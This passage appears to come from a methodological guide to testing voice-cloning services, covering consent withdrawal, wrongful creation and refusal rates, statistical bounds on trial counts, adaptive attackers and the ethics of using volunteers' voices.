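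| Running sessions | Starts a conversation before the withdrawal and continues it afterward | The voice stops, at the latest after the current sentence |
| Queued speech | Submits a long text just before the withdrawal | The rest never plays in that voice |
| Cached voices | Uses the voice on every machine before the withdrawal | Every machine refuses it |
| Fallback | Requests a fine-tuned clone after its weights are gone | The service does not switch to an instant clone |
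| Shared consent | Creates two voices under one consent | Both stop |
| Customer-held keys | Sends a copied key from a second device | Refusal |
| Training in progress | Withdraws consent while a clone is training | The run saves no voice |
| Backups | Restores an old backup on a test system | The voice stays blocked |
| Re-upload | Uploads the deleted voice's reference recording from a new account | Refusal or a request for stronger proof |
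| Other speakers | Keeps using unrelated voices throughout | They continue to work |

For a voice under a notice period, the expected result depends on the contract. The tester should check that new customers lose access immediately and that existing customers lose it on the agreed date.

Outside testers can easily miss a voice that remains cached after consent is withdrawn. If a service sends each request to one of 20 machines at random, a single refusal shows only that one machine has applied the withdrawal. Testers would need about 72 requests, on average, to reach all 20. The provider can instead send a request directly to each machine.

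### Measuring the results

The wrongful creation rate is the share of unauthorized attempts that give the tester a voice or speech that copies the target. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of authorized attempts that the service rejects. Testers should report the wrongful refusal rate both for first attempts and after the permitted retries, because most honest speakers will try again.

Testers need to report both rates separately for each case and route. Suppose a tester makes 900 unauthorized attempts through a website, which refuses them all, and 100 through an API with no check, which accepts them all. The overall wrongful creation rate is 10%, but a fraudster who uses the API succeeds every time.

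If the service produces audio, the tester compares it with genuine recordings of the target. A raw similarity score means little by itself, so it helps to place it between two reference values from the same embedding network:

position = (S_output − S_different) / (S_same − S_different)

S_same is the average similarity between two genuine recordings of one person, and S_different is the average between recordings of two different people. In Kim and colleagues' first unlearning experiments, these values were 0.66 and 0.09. An output that scored 0.20 on their network would have a position of (0.20 − 0.09)/(0.66 − 0.09) = 0.19, about a fifth of the way from a stranger to the target. The tester should use a different network from the provider's, because a service that blocks every output above a threshold on its own network will always look good on that network, even if listeners still recognize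 the target.

The tester should report both word error rate and similarity, as in the unlearning experiments. The measure of randomness from those experiments, spk-ZRF, cannot replace either metric.

Listeners can judge whether a clip and a genuine recording come from the same person. To measure how reliable they are, the tester also needs to include pairs of genuine recordings, some from one speaker and some from two. Kato cites a study of an online performer's viewers in which listeners who heard unfamiliar acting voices said "same speaker" more often when the speakers were different than when they were the same. This evidence is preliminary because the study tested one performer with a single question per condition, but a panel of strangers could be a poor guide to whether a scam call would fool the target's family. If the volunteer agrees, the panel should include people who know them.

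The main measure of revocation is the time from the withdrawal to the last successful synthesis. The clock should start when the speaker submits the request, because otherwise a provider that takes a week to read its email could report a delay of seconds. The tester requests a short sentence at regular intervals and keeps going after the first refusal. For example:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The speaker withdraws consent |
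| 10:00:10 | The service produces speech |
| 10:00:20 | The service refuses |
| 10:04:10 | Another machine produces speech |
| 10:04:20 onward | The service refuses every request |

The result is 4 minutes 10 seconds, not 10 seconds. With a request every 10 seconds, the voice could have worked for almost 10 seconds longer than measured. The tester should repeat the test with several voices and report both the typical and the longest time. The tester should also keep sending less frequent requests for weeks, because a restored backup or a model upgrade can bring a voice back long after it seems to have stopped working.

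### When a refusal still produces audio

A tester who records only the message on the screen can miss a failure. A service that streams speech may send the first second of audio before its check finishes and then display an error, so the customer still receives a sample of the cloned voice. Another service might report an error after saving the voice, which then appears in the customer's account and works normally.

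Access limits can fail in a similar way. Speechify does not let free users download generated speech, but they can listen to it, and the Consumer Federation of America's testers confirmed that a user could record the playback. The complaint describes this limit as a way to sell subscriptions, not as a safeguard, but a provider that relied on a download block to contain unauthorized clones would have the same problem.

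The tester should save all audio the service sends, including previews and incomplete files. After each refusal, they should also list the voices in the account and try to use any new ones. A provider testing its own system can search its storage as well.

A service might respond to an unauthorized cloning request by speaking the text in a stock voice without displaying a refusal. This protects the speaker, but the service should tell the customer why the voice is different. Testers should use the audio to decide whether the service passed and score the message separately for clarity.

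### How many trials are enough

Even a test without a single wrongful creation does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n:

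| Trials with no failures | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If a company had refused Consumer Reports' one attempt, that would have shown only that its failure rate was probably below 95%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. Kazempourradi and colleagues give a higher figure, 3,688, for the same rate in watermark detection because they use 97.5% confidence.

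One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a single unauthorized clone in 3,000 trials would leave rates up to 0.16% plausible. The tester should choose the number of trials in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good makes the reported rate too low.

### Counting speakers instead of clips

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated clips of one speaker usually aren't. If a blocklist recognizes Joe Biden's voice for one statement, it will probably recognize it for the next four. A common correction for n clips, with m clips per speaker, is:

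effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ describes how alike the results for one speaker are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. In the 2024 test, n was 40 and m was 5 for ElevenLabs. It always made the same blocking decision for a given politician, so ρ was 1 and the effective number is 40/5, or 8. Treating the 25 blocked clips as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 77% for the share of voices blocked. Using five blocked politicians out of eight instead gives 24% to 91%. Even the wider interval assumes that the researchers chose the politicians at random, which they did not.

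Kato's clone tests also used several clips per person, with each of two cloning systems producing 390 clones of 65 unlisted actors, six sentences for each actor. If ρ were 0.5, those 390 clips would be equivalent to about 111 independent trials. Kato calculated the uncertainty by drawing speakers at random, with repeats, 1,000 times and recomputing the results each time, which keeps all of a speaker's clips together. This method does not work when a test has no failures, because every draw will also have none, giving an upper bound of zero. In that case the tester should use 3/n as the upper bound, where n is the number of speakers.

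Pairing the same volunteers in different ways does not make up for having too few of them. A hundred people can supply 9,900 combinations of one person's reading with another's sample, but those combinations are not independent tests. A provider that has tested 300 independent speakers with no failures should claim only that its failure rate is below 1%, however many clips it used. That figure may not hold for siblings or for people with a particular accent, so the test needs enough speakers from each of these groups.

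### Attackers who adapt

Both calculations assume that future attempts resemble the test. An attacker looks for the kind of audio the service handles worst and keeps using it. Suppose the service accepts one kind of synthetic audio half the time and rejects all other unauthorized attempts, and that this kind makes up only one in 1,000 test attempts. The overall wrongful creation rate is 0.05%. A test with 3,000 trials has a 22% chance of finding no wrongful creations, and the tester would then correctly report a rate below 0.1%. An attacker who found the weak spot would succeed about half the time.

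Running more trials of some kinds of attack doesn't show whether a system would stop a kind the test leaves out. Descript's consent statement might have stopped thousands of people who read the wrong words, but it blocked none of the 40 tests in which researchers supplied a synthetic reading.

An attacker can also succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The test should therefore check that the system limits attempts per target voice as well as per account, since opening another account may require only an email address.

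Kato acknowledges that the voice actor study did not include an adaptive attacker. All the clones were straightforward copies of their targets, and nobody adjusted them to avoid a match or to resemble another actor. Kato therefore treats the measured errors as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could cause.

To find out whether attackers can get past its refusals, a provider needs a separate exercise in which skilled testers have a fixed amount of time and may change their approach after each refusal. The testers should report how many hours, attempts and dollars their first success took, because the percentage of their attempts that succeed does not estimate a general failure rate when they are searching for failures. They should give the details of any successful method to the provider and keep them out of the public report until the provider has fixed the problem. After the fix,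 they should test again with new recordings and new methods, because repeating the old ones would show only that the provider has blocked those. The provider should repeat the whole test whenever it changes its cloning model, embedding network or threshold.

### Whose voices to use

Testers can use a volunteer to stand in for someone who has not consented to a clone. The volunteer agrees to the test but never gives the service a valid consent reading. Saygili and colleagues tested Alania-2's voice comparison on consenting speakers, and Consumer Reports used one of its own employees.

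The volunteer's agreement should name the services in the test, since the tester will upload the volunteer's voice to companies that may keep it. It should also cover the kinds of attack, who will hear the results and when the tester will delete them. Volunteers must be free to withdraw. When one does, the tester has to remove the voice from every service and can measure how long each removal takes.

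Testers can also use volunteers in some cases that seem to need other people's voices. A provider can add a volunteer's voice to its blocklist to test whether the system refuses to clone protected voices. An adult volunteer can supply childhood recordings of themselves to test a ban on cloning children's voices, such as the one in ElevenLabs' terms.

One reason to test with real politicians is that outsiders can't add names to a company's blocklist. The Center for Countering Digital Hate shared its recordings only with selected journalists because it feared they would spread without context. The Consumer Federation of America's complaint links to its fake Biden clip, which repeats a message that was already well known. A tester who only wants to check a blocklist can stop as soon as the service creates the voice, or have it read a sentence about the weather. False political statements are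 necessary only for testing whether a service blocks particular content.

Kato's study is the hardest case because Kato cloned actors who are private individuals and make their living with their voices. Kato states that the actors "did not consent to being cloned" and does not treat their silence as agreement. Kato kept the clones private, reported only overall rates, and offered to remove the derived data of anyone who asked. As an independent researcher, Kato had no ethics board to consult. Kato argues that the cloning was proportionate to its defensive purpose but does not claim that this settles the matter.

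The results are useful to the actors as a group, and the safeguards were stricter than usual for speaker recognition, where researchers often collect public recordings without asking. But the offer of removal helps only actors who know about the study. The experiment compared the voices of more than 1,000 actors but cloned only about 40 to 120 listed actors in each test, plus the 65 unlisted ones. An agency or a performers' union could plausibly recruit that many volunteers, and a future study could pay them.
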